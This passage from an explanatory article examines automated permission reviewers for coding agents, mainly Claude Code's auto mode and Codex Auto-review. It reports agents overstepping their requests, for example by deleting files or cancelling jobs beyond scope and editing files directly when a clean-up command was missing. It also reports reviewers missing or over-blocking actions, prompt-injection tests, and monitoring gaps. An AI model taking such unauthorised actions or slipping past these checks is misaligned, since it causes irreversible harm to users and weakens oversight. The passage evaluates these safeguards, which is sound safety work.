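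Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09% with the permission checks off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. The tests also didn't cover every kind of attack. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack later in August that succeeded in three of five runs.

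### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also has some evidence from ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then rated each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 (a reversible change to a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

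Anthropic counted harm rated 7 or higher as serious. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of a 7. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

We would expect this if auto mode prevents accidents, but Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random. In May and June, auto mode wasn't yet the default, and Anthropic had said in March that it was no replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have used manual approval for more of their work on live databases, where a mistake would more easily reach level 7. But if people used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, the comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is.

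The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. That could happen if the systems tended to flag sessions in which the reviewer had blocked something.

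Random assignment would be the best way to settle the question. The August change of default moved many users to auto mode at about the same time, whatever they were working on, so Anthropic may be able to get a rougher answer by comparing those users' sessions before and after it.

### Careful reviewers and typical ones

Anthropic's statements about auto mode seem to conflict. In March, it called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. In August, Anthropic said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

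Both statements can be true because Anthropic was comparing auto mode with different people. In August, it was comparing auto mode with people as they usually behave, including the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when the automated reviewer caught 89%. In March, it had in mind someone who actually reads each action, and none of the August tests included a group like that.

A person would have to review very carefully to beat auto mode on the testers' commands, catching more than 89% of them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe actions with the best prompt, although their task was too different for a direct comparison. Few people could probably stay that careful through a long session, though someone checking a single database change might manage it.

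Anthropic still says that auto mode shouldn't replace "review on sensitive operations", but the new default makes that review harder. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt when an operation is about to happen. In auto mode, the user has to recognise in advance that a task will involve something sensitive, then either switch modes or write a rule that forces a prompt.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, which its researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in the post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Auto-review relies more on the sandbox, because the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In May, users still reviewed these requests by default, and Auto-review was optional.

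Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer approach in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages. It can also make read-only checks, although it rarely does. In the invoice example, it could open `summary.csv` before approving the email and find the bank details there. But text planted by an attacker could also reach the reviewer. It would also never review `rm *.txt`, because Codex would run that command inside the sandbox.

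OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% figure covers only three types of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of those extra misses weren't serious.

They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, which measures how rarely it gets in the way but not how well it recognises danger. They warn that testers misled it into approving commands and that it doesn't guarantee security.

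Auto-review also has a pattern rule, which interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Any very long session can eventually reach Anthropic's limit of 20 blocks, while only denials that come close together trigger OpenAI's second limit.

### Independent tests with vague requests

Automated reviewers did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches (separate lines of work in a code project). The requests made the user's goal clear but deliberately left out details such as exactly which items the agent could touch.

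Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the expected command for cleaning up files wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing files directly. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous requests, so they don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%.

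A follow-up from November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the failures. The researchers ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded what the agents tried to do, then resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers with one sentence added to the request. For a clean-up task, the sentence might say that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to one part of the software.

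| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Under the original requests, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The reviewers therefore had little evidence of these rules, and it would be unfair to blame all of their misses on poor judgement. The results do show that a reviewer can't reliably work out what a user hasn't said. A reviewer's verdicts can also change. On three occasions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

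Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its normal model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked many more permitted actions in another set of tasks.

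Stating the limits helped the agents as well as their reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. Qu and colleagues similarly found that Claude Code stopped overstepping once the request specified what it could touch. In both cases, though, the researchers knew exactly which limits mattered. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, while an ordinary user would have to think of them before starting.

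Reviewers still missed some forbidden actions when the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions low for authorisation but approved 16 of them, nearly always because the effect seemed small or reversible. Reviewers also made errors when they couldn't see the results of earlier actions. For example, a reviewer that sees only a command to cancel job 4127 can't tell whose job it is. In a test that used the same procedure with several models, reviewers that knew the limits missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic's decision to withhold results from its reviewer protects it from planted instructions, but makes forbidden actions harder to catch in tasks like these.

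### Monitoring across sessions

An automated reviewer works within one session. A company that wants to know whether an agent is behaving unusually has to compare many sessions, and AI developers do this with their own staff's agents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. The monitoring system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus others they hadn't. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the system missed.

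OpenAI (2026) describes using an AI agent to investigate security alerts about Codex within the company. When ordinary security software detects that Codex has done something odd on an employee's computer, the agent examines the Codex logs, including the original request, the actions and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. The request is especially useful because a standard security log might show that a program deleted some files, but not whether anyone had asked for that.

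Employers can get similar records for Cowork, with limits that depend on their plan. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the live record that Team and Enterprise owners can send to their security team. All events from one prompt share an identifier, so the team can reconstruct the run.

By default, current versions leave out the text of prompts, Claude's responses and the details of each action. In the invoice example, the security team might learn that Claude had run a program and then used the email tool, but not that the user had written "totals only". A company can choose to record this content too, but that setting doesn't apply to scheduled tasks in the cloud, which nobody watches as they run.

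Enterprise customers can also retrieve full transcripts. In July, *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) warned that Cowork sessions were missing from all of Anthropic's compliance records, on every plan. Borah works for a company that sells security tools for agents, but the gap was real. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced a test version of this coverage, which gives compliance teams the prompts, responses and tool activity together. With a transcript, an investigator could compare the invoice request with what Claude did, but only after Dana had received the email.

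People on individual plans don't get either of these tools for Cowork. They can read their own sessions and past runs of scheduled tasks, and Anthropic's systems may flag something. But they have no security team to receive an alert, and they can't see how the agent normally behaves for other people. Evan Magnussen, engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company with 550 employees, told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without these records. Individual subscribers are in roughly that position, though usually with less at stake.

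### What remains for the user

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that users can help most by stating what the reviewer can't infer. For the invoices, a user could add "delete only the text copies you made yourself", which would give the agent a clearer instruction and the reviewer a rule to check the deletion against. A deny rule would be cruder, since it might forbid all deletions, but it would still apply if the agent lost track of its instructions.

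Limits on access matter when a reviewer can't be expected to recognise the danger. In his response to Anthropic's August announcement, Willison imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it fetches steals all the data it can reach. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

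Users also still have to answer some questions themselves. In auto mode, these include prompts after repeated blocks and a question the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the working folder. If Claude tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, a prompt appears in the terminal. Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes, which is a sensible default for someone who has walked away.

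With so few prompts, approval fatigue should be less of a problem. But a user who returns to a question after an hour may not remember enough to answer it well, and if most repeated blocks are false alarms, users could learn to dismiss them too. Anthropic helps prevent careless approval by requiring users who lift a block by typing a message to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't said which branch Claude may overwrite.

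Finally, users may not want to delegate some steps at all. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, a setting that would have held the email to Dana until the user looked at it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each comment before Claude posts it on a colleague's work. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies every action himself. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, and all three work in engineering, so their habits are weak evidence that an ordinary Cowork user would know when to switch.
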